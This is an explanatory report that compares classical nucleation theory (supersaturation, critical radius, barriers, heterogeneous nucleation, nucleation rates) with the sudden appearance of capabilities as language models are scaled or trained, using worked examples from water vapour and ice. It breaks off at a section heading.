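# Classical nucleation theory and the sudden appearance of capabilities in larger AI models

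## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Classical nucleation theory is the standard account of how a new phase of matter begins to form inside an old one, such as droplets in a vapour, or crystals or bubbles in a liquid. Physicists and chemists use it to explain why such changes often start after a delay and then proceed quickly. Some machine-learning researchers have used its terms, and in a few cases its equations, to describe neural networks that seem to acquire a new capability suddenly. A capability here means something a model can do, measured by a stated test.

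Ice is the stable form of water below 0 °C, but clean water a few degrees below this often stays liquid for a long time, and small droplets of very pure water can stay liquid below −30 °C. Freezing is quick once it starts. In a demonstration from the University of Barcelona, a few ice crystals fall into a bottle of supercooled water and the whole bottle freezes within seconds.

The other picture comes from arithmetic tests on language models, the programs behind chatbots. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite a well-known example. On a test of three-digit addition, where guessing scores almost nothing, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

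This report asks whether the theory that explains the freezing also predicts the jump in the scores, or whether the two only look alike. Predicting the jump would require something measurable in a network that corresponds to each part of the theory: the driving force that favours the new state, the size a fragment of that state must reach before it grows, the waiting time, and the surface between the old state and the new. The two could look alike without any of these. They also differ in that the water is a single sample watched over time, while the three addition scores come from three separate models, each tested after its training had ended.

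### Training, loss and scale

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable constants, called parameters. In a language model, the function takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The parameters start as random numbers. At each step of training, the training program runs the network on a batch of text, calculates which way to change each parameter to make the tokens that actually followed more probable, and shifts all the parameters slightly. Nobody writes in the rules of grammar or addition, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes what a new model can do as "discovered, not designed".

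The loss is the average penalty for wrong predictions, which training reduces. For a language model it is usually the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 1.39 when *p* is 1/4, 0.69 when *p* is 1/2, and 0 when *p* is 1. Chance affects a training run through the starting values of the parameters and the order of the text. One number, the random seed, fixes both, so two runs with the same design and data can differ if their seeds differ.

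Scale can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. As researchers increase all three together, the loss falls along a smooth curve that they can extrapolate. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that such curves span more than seven orders of magnitude.

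A model's loss can fall smoothly even if individual capabilities appear suddenly, because the loss averages over a very large number of predictions and any one capability affects only a few of them. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) supports the hypothesis that a network learns many separate things, each abruptly and at a different time, and that these jumps add up to a smooth curve.

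### The 2022 definition

Wei and colleagues are better known for describing scores that do not follow the smooth curve. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On their graphs, the score stays near the level of random guessing until models reach some threshold of scale, then rises well above that level. For example, on a set of multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better.

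People can also be misled before such a jump occurs. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 failed to beat chance, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be at fault. Wei and colleagues point out that Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters, without the major redesign the GPT-3 team had proposed.

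These models are old, and the tests are easy by present standards, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the same definition. It also warns that the suddenness may come from how researchers score the tests.

The definition that started the debate is also loose. As CSET observes, the formal sentence mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper depends on both. Read literally, it would cover a capability that grew gradually, just as a professional basketball player has abilities that the same person lacked at age five. This looseness allows different readings of the same addition scores. Wei and colleagues list 13 billion parameters as the size at which three-digit addition and subtraction emerge, while Krakauer and colleagues call the 8% score at that size a slight improvement and place the sudden rise at 175 billion. The second size is more than thirteen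 times the first, and no model was measured between them, so a gradual rise would look like a jump.

Not all physicists define emergence as sudden either. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines it by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. He lists discontinuity among the traits people associate with emergence, but adds that nobody has established whether those traits are necessary or sufficient for novelty. So a capability can be emergent in his sense and arrive smoothly, and whether it arrives through a process like freezing is a separate question.

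### Three horizontal axes

A graph of a sudden capability means little until its author names what runs along the bottom. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes this a matter of definition. The quantity on the vertical axis is

*A*ₛ = average of *m*(*M*ₛ, *x*, *y*) over the test questions *x* with answers *y*,

where *M*ₛ is the model at setting *s* and *m* is the scoring rule. A change in the questions, in the scoring rule or in the meaning of *s* produces a different claim, and evidence for one does not carry over to another.

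The setting *s* can be the number of steps within one training run. The researcher saves copies of the network as it trains and tests each one, so the graph follows a single network through time. If *s* is the size of the model, each point is a different network with its own complete training run. The researcher can also vary the data by keeping the design fixed and training new networks on more text or a different mixture of text.

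Authors often conflate jumps across model sizes with jumps during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, mentions both in one sentence and treats both as signs of phase transitions. The difference matters because a jump during training can look like a jump across sizes. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that capabilities appear at random moments, across both random seeds and training steps, and that larger models acquire them faster on average. If that holds generally, a small model that scores at chance may have stopped training before its jump. The step in the graph across sizes would then come from differences in how long models take to jump, not from a threshold size.

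Published graphs rarely separate the effects of training compute, number of parameters and amount of data. Wei and colleagues plotted scores against training compute, and found curves of similar shape when they used the number of parameters, because the two rise roughly in proportion within most model families. They made no such plots for the amount of data, since many families use the same number of training examples at every size. The ratio of compute to parameters can differ between families. For example, the model Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters at similar compute. Krakauer and colleagues argue that the temperature of water is one number, whereas "scale" stands for a huge body of interdependent text, a huge set of interdependent parameters, or both.

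The same confusion can arise with freezing water. Someone who wants to find ice in a bottle at −5 °C can wait longer, use a larger bottle, or use water with less salt dissolved in it. All of these raise the chance of finding ice, but for different reasons, and a theory of freezing has to treat them differently.

### Phases, barriers and kinds of transition

A phase is a regime in which a large system behaves in one stable, qualitatively distinct way, such as liquid water or ice. An order parameter is a measurable quantity that tells two phases apart, such as density for vapour and liquid. Some physicists also require the quantity to be exactly zero in one phase. By that stricter standard, boiling water has no order parameter, according to lecture notes from the University of Helsinki. A control parameter is the quantity, such as temperature, that an experimenter varies to drive the system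 from one phase to another.

At a fixed temperature, a system settles into the phase with the lowest free energy. In its simplest form, free energy is the energy minus the temperature times the entropy, where entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements look the same from outside. A network can have a statistical counterpart, which falls when the network fits its data better or when more parameter settings produce the same behaviour. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) derives such a quantity for a small network, and its primer on the physics gives simple curves for free energy *F* against an order parameter *m*.

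Take first

*F*(*m*) = (*r*/2)*m*² + (*u*/4)*m*⁴, with *u* positive,

where *r* changes with the control parameter. While *r* is positive the curve has one valley, at *m* = 0. Once *r* turns negative the lowest points lie at *m* = ±√(−*r*/*u*), which start at zero and move outward without a jump. This is a continuous transition. A piece of iron makes one as it cools through about 770 °C: its magnetisation starts to grow from nothing at a definite temperature.

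A different curve gives a jump:

*F*(*m*) = (*r*/2)*m*² − (*w*/4)*m*⁴ + (*v*/6)*m*⁶.

Take *w* = 4 and *v* = 3. When *r* is above 4/3, the only valley is at *m* = 0. Below 4/3, a second, shallower valley appears well away from zero, with a mirror image at negative *m*. At the transition point, *r* = 1, the curve becomes ½*m*²(1 − *m*²)², and the valleys at *m* = 0 and *m* = 1 are equally deep, with a hump of height 2/27 between them. As *r* falls further, the new valley becomes the deeper one, but a system at *m* = 0 still has to cross the hump to reach it. The system is then in a metastable state, and the hump is the barrier. The barrier vanishes only at *r* = 0, the spinodal, where the state at *m* = 0 becomes unstable and the system leaves it at once.

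If *r* then rises again, a system in the new valley can stay there until *r* = 4/3. The change happens at different values of *r* depending on whether *r* is rising or falling, which is called hysteresis.

A transition of this kind, such as freezing or boiling, is called first-order. The University of Warwick's lecture notes *Statistical Mechanics of Complex Systems* use the term "abrupt" because the order parameter jumps. Supercooled water is in the metastable state. Random thermal motion assembles a small cluster of ice somewhere in the bottle, so the water does not cross the barrier all at once. The critical nucleus is the cluster at the top of the barrier, which is equally likely to grow or dissolve.

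A crossover is a smooth, sometimes rapid change with no critical point. Honey in a refrigerator, for example, stiffens gradually rather than at a particular temperature. Water can also change from liquid to vapour without boiling. The line of temperatures and pressures at which it boils ends at about 374 °C and 218 atmospheres, so changing the temperature and pressure along a path around that endpoint turns liquid into vapour without a transition.

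The three kinds can look much the same in a finite set of measurements. Lavie and colleagues add that, strictly, a phase transition exists only in an infinitely large system, and that in anything smaller the sharp change is smoothed out. The smoothing is too slight to notice in a litre of water, which holds some 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, but it may be easy to see in a small network.

Their own experiment shows that networks can produce all three. They trained a single layer of attention (the operation by which a network weighs the other tokens in a text) to copy the preceding token, using different amounts of training data. With standard attention, the order parameter jumped at around 300 training sequences, a first-order transition. With a simplified linear form, the network went through a continuous transition and later a crossover. Observers get some warning of a continuous transition because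 fluctuations grow as it approaches, but the order parameter may show no sign of a first-order transition beforehand.

### Three strengths of claim

Researchers who compare a network with freezing water may be making claims of very different strength. Often "phase transition" is a loose image for a large change. Wei and colleagues used it for any dramatic change in overall behaviour that no one would have expected from smaller systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses the term for qualitative shifts in general, "without assuming that they change simultaneously or discontinuously". This usage is legitimate, but no measurement could count against it.

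A claim of shared mathematical form is stronger, because it requires some order parameter of the network to follow a curve like the ones above. If that curve has two valleys, metastable states and hysteresis should follow, and experiments can look for both. Krakauer and colleagues' doubts apply here, since they find it unclear that the capabilities of language models have distinct phases. Lavie and colleagues answer this doubt for one small network on one task. But their theory identifies the state that the data favour at each amount of training data, whether or not training reaches it, so the two valleys and their depths do not determine the step at which a run will cross from one to the other.

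Nucleation theory adds a rate, which could make it possible to predict quantitatively when a capability appears. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) makes the most direct attempt, with a rate law for language models based on nucleation. Such a law counts as a prediction if someone measures its inputs before the capability appears and it then gives the right training step, model size or amount of data. Fitting the law afterwards is much easier, because a formula with an adjustable barrier height can match any single delay.

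## How a new phase starts: supersaturation, surface cost and critical size

Nucleation theory can make predictions because it calculates the barrier from quantities that a chemist can measure before any droplet forms. For a vapour, these are the temperature, the supersaturation, the surface tension of the liquid and the volume of one molecule. The simplest case is homogeneous nucleation, in which a droplet forms in pure vapour, away from dust and walls.

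### The gain and the cost

Water in a closed container evaporates until molecules return to the liquid as fast as they leave it. The vapour pressure is then at its equilibrium value. The supersaturation *S* is the actual vapour pressure divided by the equilibrium pressure over a flat water surface, so vapour at *S* = 4 has four times that equilibrium pressure.

At *S* = 1 a molecule has the same free energy in the vapour as in the liquid. Compressing the vapour leaves each molecule less room, which lowers its entropy and raises its free energy. In an ideal gas the rise is *kT* ln *S* per molecule, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The liquid hardly compresses, so its free energy stays almost the same. Each molecule that moves from the vapour into a droplet therefore lowers the total free energy by *kT* ln *S*, and this decrease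 is the driving force. It is 0.69 *kT* per molecule at *S* = 2 and 1.39 *kT* at *S* = 4, where *kT* is roughly the energy of one molecule's random thermal motion.

Forming the droplet's surface also requires free energy, because a molecule at the surface has fewer neighbours attracting it than one surrounded by liquid. The surface tension γ is the free energy required per unit of area.

A spherical droplet of radius *r* contains 4π*r*³/3*v* molecules, where *v* is the volume of one molecule in the liquid, and has a surface area of 4π*r*². Forming it changes the free energy by

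Δ*G*(*r*) = −(4π*r*³/3*v*) *kT* ln *S* + 4π*r*²γ.

The gain grows with the cube of the radius and the cost only with the square. The cost is larger in a small droplet because so many of its molecules lie at the surface, but the gain overtakes it as the droplet grows. For water at 22 °C and *S* = 4, with γ = 0.073 N/m and *v* = 3.0 × 10⁻²⁹ m³, the two terms are as follows, in units of *kT*:

| Molecules in the droplet | Gain from condensing | Cost of the surface | Net cost, Δ*G* |
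|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 39 | 25 |
| 30 | 42 | 81 | 39 |
| 65 | 90 | 135 | 45 |
| 150 | 208 | 236 | 28 |
| 220 | 305 | 305 | 0 |
| 300 | 416 | 375 | −41 |

The free energy needed to form a droplet rises until the droplet has about 65 molecules, then falls. A droplet of 150 molecules still has a higher free energy than the vapour it came from, but each molecule it adds reduces the difference.

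### Critical radius and barrier

At the peak, a small change in radius leaves Δ*G* unchanged, so its derivative with respect to *r* is zero:

−(4π*r*²/*v*) *kT* ln *S* + 8π*r*γ = 0.

Solving for *r* gives the critical radius,

*r*\* = 2γ*v*/(*kT* ln *S*),

and putting this radius back into Δ*G*(*r*) gives the barrier,

Δ*G*\* = 16πγ³*v*²/(3(*kT* ln *S*)²).

At the critical radius, the free energy gained from the new phase's volume offsets exactly two thirds of the surface cost. The barrier is the remaining third, as *Simulation of fluid-solid coexistence in finite volumes* (2012) points out.

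For the water in the table, *r*\* is about 0.78 nanometres and the barrier about 45 *kT*. Lowering the supersaturation *S* from 4 to 2 halves ln *S*, which doubles the critical radius and quadruples the barrier to about 180 *kT*. The critical nucleus then needs eight times as many molecules, about 520. The expected number of clusters of a given size is proportional to exp(−Δ*G*/*kT*), which is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ for a barrier of 45 *kT* and less than 10⁻⁷⁸ for one of 180 *kT*. Vapour at *S* = 2 is well past the point where liquid becomes the stable state, but without dust or walls it would in practice never condense.

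The same equations describe a crystal forming in a supercooled liquid, with a different expression for the driving force. *Modeling of Nucleation Processes* (Clouet, 2010) gives the gain per molecule as approximately the latent heat of melting multiplied by (*T*ₘ − *T*)/*T*ₘ, where *T*ₘ is the melting temperature. For water at −5 °C, the gain is only about 0.05 *kT*. If the surface tension between ice and water is about 0.03 N/m, the critical radius is roughly 10 nanometres and the barrier is nearly 4,000 *kT*, which is why a bottle of clean water stays liquid at this temperature.

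The amount of water in the bottle does not appear in the formula for Δ*G*\*, because only one small region has to cross the barrier. Starting in one region creates a surface between the old and new phases, which takes energy to form. If all the water had to pass through an intermediate state together, the barrier would be proportional to the water's volume, and nothing as large as a bottle would ever freeze.

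### Why a small cluster usually dissolves

Below the critical radius, adding a molecule raises the free energy and losing one lowers it. Molecules on a strongly curved droplet surface have fewer neighbours than those on a flat one, so they escape more easily. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, published an equation for this effect in 1871. In its modern form, the equation gives the vapour pressure in balance with a droplet of radius *r* as exp(2γ*v*/*rkT*) times the equilibrium pressure over a flat surface.

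A droplet with a radius of 0.5 nanometres, or about 17 molecules, needs 8.6 times the flat-surface pressure to keep its size, so in vapour at *S* = 4 it loses molecules about twice as fast as it gains them. A droplet with a radius of 1 nanometre, or about 140 molecules, needs 2.9 times the flat-surface pressure, so at *S* = 4 it gains roughly four molecules for every three it loses. Setting the required pressure ratio equal to *S* gives the critical radius again.

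Every droplet must begin as a cluster of a few molecules, and a cluster that small loses molecules faster than it gains them, on average. Condensation can still start because the individual gains and losses are random. Clusters form and break up all the time, and very occasionally one gains enough molecules to reach the critical size. At that size it is as likely to shrink as to grow, and it becomes unlikely to evaporate only once it has grown somewhat larger.

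*Pathways to self-organization* (Jungblut and Dellago, 2016) traces classical nucleation theory to the 19th-century work of Josiah Willard Gibbs, which supplied the thermodynamics of a small region with a volume and a surface. That gives the height of the barrier but not how often clusters cross it. Max Volmer and A. Weber added the dynamics in 1926, assuming that clusters grow and shrink one particle at a time (*Entropy-Driven Phase Transitions in Colloidal Systems*, 2012). In 1935 Richard Becker and Werner Döring wrote a linked set of equations for the numbers of clusters of every size. According to Clouet, they corrected the earlier formula, which overestimated the rate because it ignored critical clusters that dissolve instead of growing.

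### How far to trust a droplet of 65 molecules

The derivation assumes that a tiny cluster is a sphere with a sharp edge, the density of ordinary liquid and the surface tension of a flat surface. In a droplet of 65 water molecules, about three quarters of the volume lies within one molecule's width of the edge, so the droplet may not have an inside and a surface in the usual sense.

The approximation may work better than this suggests. Clouet compares the theory with atom-by-atom simulations of an aluminium alloy containing zirconium, and finds that it correctly predicts the numbers of clusters below the critical size. The theory is much less reliable for nucleation rates. Jungblut and Dellago report that its predicted rates often differ from measured values by orders of magnitude. One reason is that the barrier depends on the cube of the surface tension γ. If the true γ of the small droplet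 were 10% higher than the value for a flat surface, a barrier of 45 *kT* would become 60 *kT*, and critical clusters would be about three million times rarer.

The formula also gives a positive barrier at every finite supersaturation, so it has no spinodal. In Clouet's treatment of a two-component mixture, the curvature of the free energy decides whether there is a barrier. The classical formula applies only where the curve bends upward. There, a slight separation of the components raises the free energy and dies away, so the mixture can separate only by nucleation. Where the curve bends downward, any slight separation lowers the free energy and keeps growing.

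### Nucleation on a surface

Most real transitions begin on something, such as a dust particle, a scratch or the container wall. Physicists call this heterogeneous nucleation. A droplet on a solid forms a cap, which is part of a sphere cut off by the surface. The contact angle θ is the angle between the solid and the droplet's edge, measured through the droplet. It is small when the liquid spreads over the solid and large when it beads up.

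The angle depends on the costs of the three kinds of surface that meet at the edge. If σ₁ is the cost per unit area between solid and vapour, and σ₂ between solid and liquid, the edge is in balance when

σ₁ = σ₂ + γ cos θ.

A cap of radius *r* has a smaller volume than the full sphere by the factor

*f*(θ) = (2 + cos θ)(1 − cos θ)²/4.

The droplet's surface energy has two parts. The curved top has an area of 2π*r*²(1 − cos θ) and an energy of γ per unit area. The flat base has an area of π*r*² sin² θ, where a solid–liquid surface replaces a solid–vapour one and changes the energy per unit area by σ₂ − σ₁, or −γ cos θ. The two parts add up to 4π*r*²γ *f*(θ). The solid therefore reduces the surface energy and the free energy released by condensation by the same factor. The whole curve of Δ*G* against *r* is multiplied by *f*(θ), which lowers its peak but leaves it at the same radius.

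At a contact angle of 180°, the factor *f* is 1 and the solid does not lower the barrier. At 90° the cap is a hemisphere and the barrier is halved. At 0° the new phase spreads over the solid as a film, and there is no barrier. At 60° the factor is 0.16, which lowers the barrier for water vapour at *S* = 4 from about 45 *kT* to about 7 *kT*. The critical radius is still 0.78 nanometres, but it is now the radius of curvature of a shallow cap that contains about 10 molecules instead of 65. *Phase-field modeling of crystal nucleation in undercooled liquids* (2019) explains that thermal fluctuations need to form only the part of the homogeneous nucleus that meets the wall at the right angle.

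Nucleation happens mostly on impurities, even though they are scarce. Only molecules next to a suitable surface have the lower barrier, while homogeneous nucleation can begin anywhere in the vapour. But lowering the barrier from 45 to 7 *kT* multiplies the chance of a critical cluster at any one place by about 3 × 10¹⁶. Even if only one molecule in ten billion touched such a surface, critical clusters would be some three million times more common there than in all the rest of the vapour. Homogeneous nucleation of ice needs about −38 °C, while water containing the right particles can freeze a few degrees below zero. *Thermodynamic principles of emerging cryopreservation technologies* (2026), which deals with cooling living tissue without forming ice, lists container walls and cell membranes among the surfaces where ice starts.

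The contact angle is a weaker input than the surface tension because researchers can measure it for a drop of water on glass but not for a cap of ten molecules. *Heterogeneous ice nucleation on model substrates* (2026) computed the nucleation rate on simulated surfaces and worked backwards through the classical theory to find the angle. An angle found this way summarises how well a surface promotes freezing but does not independently predict it. The theory can also underestimate how readily vapour condenses on small particles. *Heterogeneous condensation of the Lennard-Jones vapor onto a nanoscale seed particle* (2011) cites experiments in which vapour condensed on particles 1 to 24 nanometres across at supersaturations well below the classical prediction.

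### What a seed crystal does

In 1724 Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit found that boiled water in sealed containers stayed liquid outdoors on winter nights as cold as −9 °C. When he dropped small ice crystals into it, the water froze suddenly. A piece of the new phase removes the barrier because molecules can attach to it directly, without first covering a foreign surface or forming a critical cluster.

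A seed crystal must be larger than the critical size, or it dissolves. This is easy to achieve in practice, since an ice crystal a tenth of a millimetre across has a radius about 5,000 times the critical radius at −5 °C. A seed does not change the driving force, so in water above 0 °C it melts. Adding one is therefore a good test of why a system has not changed. If the transformation starts at once, the stable state was already available and only the barrier was preventing the change.

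Foreign particles can act as imperfect seed crystals. In 1947 the atmospheric scientist Bernard Vonnegut showed that silver iodide promotes freezing, and proposed that this is because the spacing of its atoms nearly matches that of ice. *Ice nucleation on microcline (001) in the absence of active sites* (Schneider, Nilsson and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations suggesting that no single such property reliably predicts how well a surface promotes freezing. A good surface may also need the right symmetry and pattern of attraction to water.

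### Chance events or fixed differences between sites

If a scientist suspends dust in water, divides the water into a hundred equal drops and cools them slowly, the drops freeze at different temperatures, perhaps over a range of ten degrees or more. Two explanations for this spread have competed since about 1950.

On the stochastic account, every part of the dust's surface is equally good at forming ice. A critical cluster appears at a random moment, so chance determines which drops freeze first. On the singular account, each particle has a few special sites, such as cracks or steps, that each start ice at a particular temperature. A drop freezes when it cools to the temperature of its most effective site, and chance plays little part. *Immersion freezing in particle-based aerosol-cloud microphysics* (Arabas, Curtis and colleagues, 2023) traces the first view to Vonnegut's 1948 experiments,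 in which drops suspended in oil kept freezing over time at nearly constant temperature, and the second to a statistical theory that Levine published in 1950.

Chance and fixed sites would both produce a spread of freezing temperatures in a single round of cooling. Thawing the drops and freezing them again can separate the two explanations, because the order of freezing should change each time if it depends on chance and repeat if it depends on fixed sites. Vali (2008), in *Repeatability and randomness in heterogeneous freezing nucleation*, did this over many cycles with drops that froze between −6 and −24 °C. The rank correlation between successive rounds was above 0.9, where 1 means exactly the same order. Most drops' freezing temperatures changed by less than 1 °C. About a sixth of the changes were larger, up to 5 °C in either direction, which Vali attributed to alterations in the particles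 themselves.

These results count heavily against luck as the main cause of the spread, at least in those drops. But the drops contained mixtures of different materials, so some of the agreement between rounds could come from some drops holding a better material than others. That part of the agreement would not show that the surface of a single material has special sites.

Holding the temperature steady is a different way to test whether chance or fixed sites control freezing. If chance alone controls it in a set of equal drops, the same fraction of the remaining liquid drops should freeze each minute. If fixed sites alone control it, freezing should stop as soon as cooling stops. Vali (2014), in *Interpretation of freezing nucleation experiments*, reports that some drops keep freezing, but at a falling rate, and most of the rest stay liquid. This matches neither prediction. After a brief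 warming, the rate becomes very low but not zero.

Vali explains this with a model he and Stansbury proposed in 1966, which gives each site a characteristic temperature and a random element. A site's chance of starting ice each second rises by many orders of magnitude as the drop cools through a narrow range around that temperature. The best site in a drop roughly determines the temperature at which the drop freezes, and chance shifts it slightly. Slower cooling should raise the average freezing temperature slightly, because each site has more time to act while the drop is still relatively warm. Vali puts this shift at less than 1 °C for a reasonable range of cooling rates.

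*Stochastic nucleation processes and substrate abundance explain time-dependent freezing in supercooled droplets* (Knopf, Alpert and colleagues, 2020) explains the falling rate without special sites. Drops of equal volume contain different amounts of dust surface. Drops with more surface tend to freeze first and leave behind drops with less, so the rate falls even if every patch of surface is identical. The team froze drops containing illite, a clay mineral, in three experiments at constant temperature and three with steady cooling. A model with one rate per unit area at each temperature reproduced the main trends in both, although it tended to predict too little freezing during cooling.

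The fit required the surface area per drop to vary by two to three orders of magnitude. Knopf and colleagues consider this range reasonable, given how particles clump and settle, but they fitted the distribution rather than measuring it. A uniform distribution of areas also worked about as well as a lognormal one. The freezing data are therefore consistent with unequal areas causing the falling rate, but don't prove it. This explanation also relies on lasting differences between the drops. The dispute with Vali is over whether the drops differ in the quality of the surface they contain or only in its area.

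Schneider and colleagues directly observed where ice forms on two feldspar minerals with the same chemical composition. They grew ice from vapour, let it evaporate, and grew it again, recording where the crystals appeared each time. On sanidine, crystals were five times as likely to form at a step edge as they would have been if scattered at random. On microcline, they also formed on the flat areas between steps, and in different places each time. Each mineral supports one of the two accounts. The experiment was done at −128 °C, in a near vacuum and on tiny areas of crystal, so it may have missed the rare sites that matter most in a cloud droplet. Ice appeared on such small areas only at high supersaturations, and at the lower end of the range it formed preferentially at step edges even on microcline.

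The formulas for the barrier suggest why the choice of account depends on the driving force. For vapour at *S* = 4, a surface with a contact angle of 60° lowers the barrier to about 7 *kT*. At *S* = 2, reaching the same barrier requires an angle of about 40°, and the site must fit a nucleus of twice the radius. With a weak driving force, nuclei can form at only a few unusually good sites, whose positions determine where and when the change starts. A stronger driving force lets them form on ordinary surface too, and there is much more of it, so the starting points look random.

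Experiments on kaolinite, another clay mineral, fit this pattern. Song, Marcolli and colleagues (2026, *Ice nucleation by kaolinite*) sorted the particles by size and froze them in water drops. At about −33 °C, particles of all sizes had the same number of active sites per unit area, as expected if ice forms on ordinary surface. At about −13 °C, particles 6 to 12 micrometres across had up to a hundred times as many active sites per unit area as smaller ones. Images showed that particles of this size often have thick stacks of well-aligned plates, whose edges provide the large continuous areas that a nucleus needs at warmer temperatures.

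Arabas and colleagues show that the two accounts are also related mathematically. Adding up the random freezing events over a period of steady cooling gives a formula whose only variable is temperature, like the formula for fixed sites. But its constants depend on how fast the drops cooled. Measurements at one cooling rate can therefore fit the fixed-site formula even if freezing is random, and a curve fitted to them in the laboratory can be wrong for a cloud that cools at a different rate.

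The same ambiguity arises when neural networks trained with different random seeds acquire a capability at different points in training. The seed fixes both the starting parameters, which resemble the fixed contents of a drop, and the order of the data, which is closer to the random motion of molecules. We cannot tell from the timing alone which one caused the difference. The nearest equivalent to refreezing a drop is to retrain from the same starting parameters with the data in a new order.

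## How long nucleation takes, and why its onset looks sharp

The height of the barrier does not by itself give a waiting time. The wait also depends on how many places a critical cluster could form in, and on how fast molecules arrive there. Classical theory combines these in a formula for the nucleation rate *J*, the expected number of growing nuclei per unit volume and time:

*J* = *J*₀ exp(−Δ*G*\*/*kT*).

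### From the barrier to a rate

The exponential factor is roughly the fraction of possible sites that hold a critical cluster at any moment. The prefactor *J*₀ is the product of the number of sites per unit volume, the rate at which molecules join a critical cluster, and a correction named after the physicist Yakov Zeldovich.

For water vapour at 22 °C and *S* = 4, each cubic centimetre contains about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ molecules, and a cluster could start from any of them. A critical cluster of 65 molecules gains about 3 × 10⁹ molecules a second. It also loses molecules, and because the barrier is nearly flat at the top, it may cross the critical size repeatedly before it finally grows or dissolves. The Zeldovich correction, about 0.034 here, prevents each crossing from being counted as a new nucleus.

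The product of the three is about 2.5 × 10²⁶ per cubic centimetre per second. Obeidat, Li and Wilemski (2004), in *Nucleation Rates of Water and Heavy Water using Equations of State*, give the same prefactor in a single expression,

*J*₀ = √(2γ/π*m*) *v* (*P*/*kT*)²,

where *P* is the vapour pressure and *m* the mass of one molecule. An error in the prefactor matters much less than one in the barrier. If *J*₀ is wrong by a factor of ten, the effect on the rate is the same as an error of 2.3 *kT* in a barrier of 45 *kT*.

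### Waiting for the first nucleus

Suppose *J* is constant throughout a volume *V*. In a short interval d*t*, the chance that a growing nucleus appears is *JV* d*t*, and the chance that none appears is 1 − *JV* d*t*. What happens in one interval does not affect the next, so the chance of seeing none during a time *t* is the product of *t*/d*t* such factors. As the intervals shrink, this product approaches exp(−*JVt*). The chance of at least one nucleus by time *t* is therefore

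*P*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*JVt*).

The waiting times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/(*JV*), so they vary widely even among identical samples. Out of a hundred samples, about five nucleate within the first twentieth of the average wait, and about five take more than three times the average. A sample that has stayed liquid for an hour is no more likely to freeze in the next minute than it was at the start.

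Gispen and Dijkstra (2023), in *Brute-force nucleation rates of hard spheres compared with rare-event methods*, checked this pattern in simulations of 20,000 spheres that crystallise when packed closely enough. They ran the simulation repeatedly at each density and recorded when the pressure fell sharply, which marks crystallisation. The fraction of runs still uncrystallised fell exponentially, as the theory requires. They then calculated the rate as

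*J* = ℓ/(*Vt*),

where ℓ is the number of runs that crystallised and *t* is the total time simulated. The total includes the runs that never crystallised, because leaving them out would make the rate look too high. Between 3 and 17 events per density were enough to find the rate to within about half an order of magnitude.

Each sample changes abruptly because the nucleus usually grows much faster than it forms. In the simulations of *Heterogeneous ice nucleation with TIP4P/Ice* (2026), supercooled water sits against a solid surface for some time, and then its energy drops suddenly as ice spreads through it. The average of many such runs would instead follow the smooth curve 1 − exp(−*JVt*).

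In a large volume, by contrast, many nuclei form before the first has grown far. The random timing of each one therefore hardly matters, and the whole sample transforms after nearly the same wait in every repeat of the experiment.

### Why there seems to be a threshold

The rate formula is smooth, with no threshold at any supersaturation *S* above 1, but it rises very steeply with *S*. The table applies it to water vapour at 22 °C, assuming the supersaturation stays constant during the wait.

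| Supersaturation *S* | Barrier, in *kT* | Nuclei per cm³ per second | Average wait in 1 cm³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 181 | 2 × 10⁻⁵³ | 2 × 10⁴⁵ years |
| 2.5 | 104 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 300 billion years |
| 3 | 72 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 days |
| 3.3 | 61 | 0.6 | 2 seconds |
| 3.5 | 55 | 170 | 6 milliseconds |
| 4 | 45 | 6 × 10⁶ | 0.2 microseconds |

Raising *S* from 3 to 4 lowers the barrier by about 27 *kT*, which multiplies the exponential factor by about 5 × 10¹¹. Someone who watches one cubic centimetre for one second has a 2% chance of seeing a nucleus at *S* = 3.2 and a 43% chance at 3.3. At 3.4 a nucleus is practically certain, so condensation appears to that observer to have a threshold at 3.3.

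An observer who waits a day instead of a second would place the threshold at about 3.0. Watching 86 litres for a second would give the same result, because only the product *JVt* matters. The threshold is therefore kinetic, because it depends on the size of the sample and the length of the experiment. Liquid becomes the stable state at *S* = 1 regardless of either.

The instrument also affects the measured onset. In *Tracking water vapor homogeneous nucleation and droplet growth with spectroscopy and holography*, Sagan, Pokrifka and colleagues (2026) note that scientists usually put the onset for water vapour at *S* = 4 and 20 °C, but that this figure depends strongly on the smallest size and number of droplets the equipment can detect.

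The threshold for freezing also depends on the size of the drop. *Heterogeneous ice nucleation with TIP4P/Ice* cites experiments in which pure water froze at around 235 K (−38 °C) in microscopic drops and at 210 K (−63 °C) in nanoscopic ones. A smaller drop needs a higher nucleation rate per unit volume to freeze in the time available, and it reaches that rate only at a lower temperature. The pressure inside a very small drop is also higher, which affects the freezing rate, and *Homogeneous Ice Nucleation Rate in Water Droplets* (2020) corrects for this in its predictions.

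### Counting the molecules in a critical nucleus

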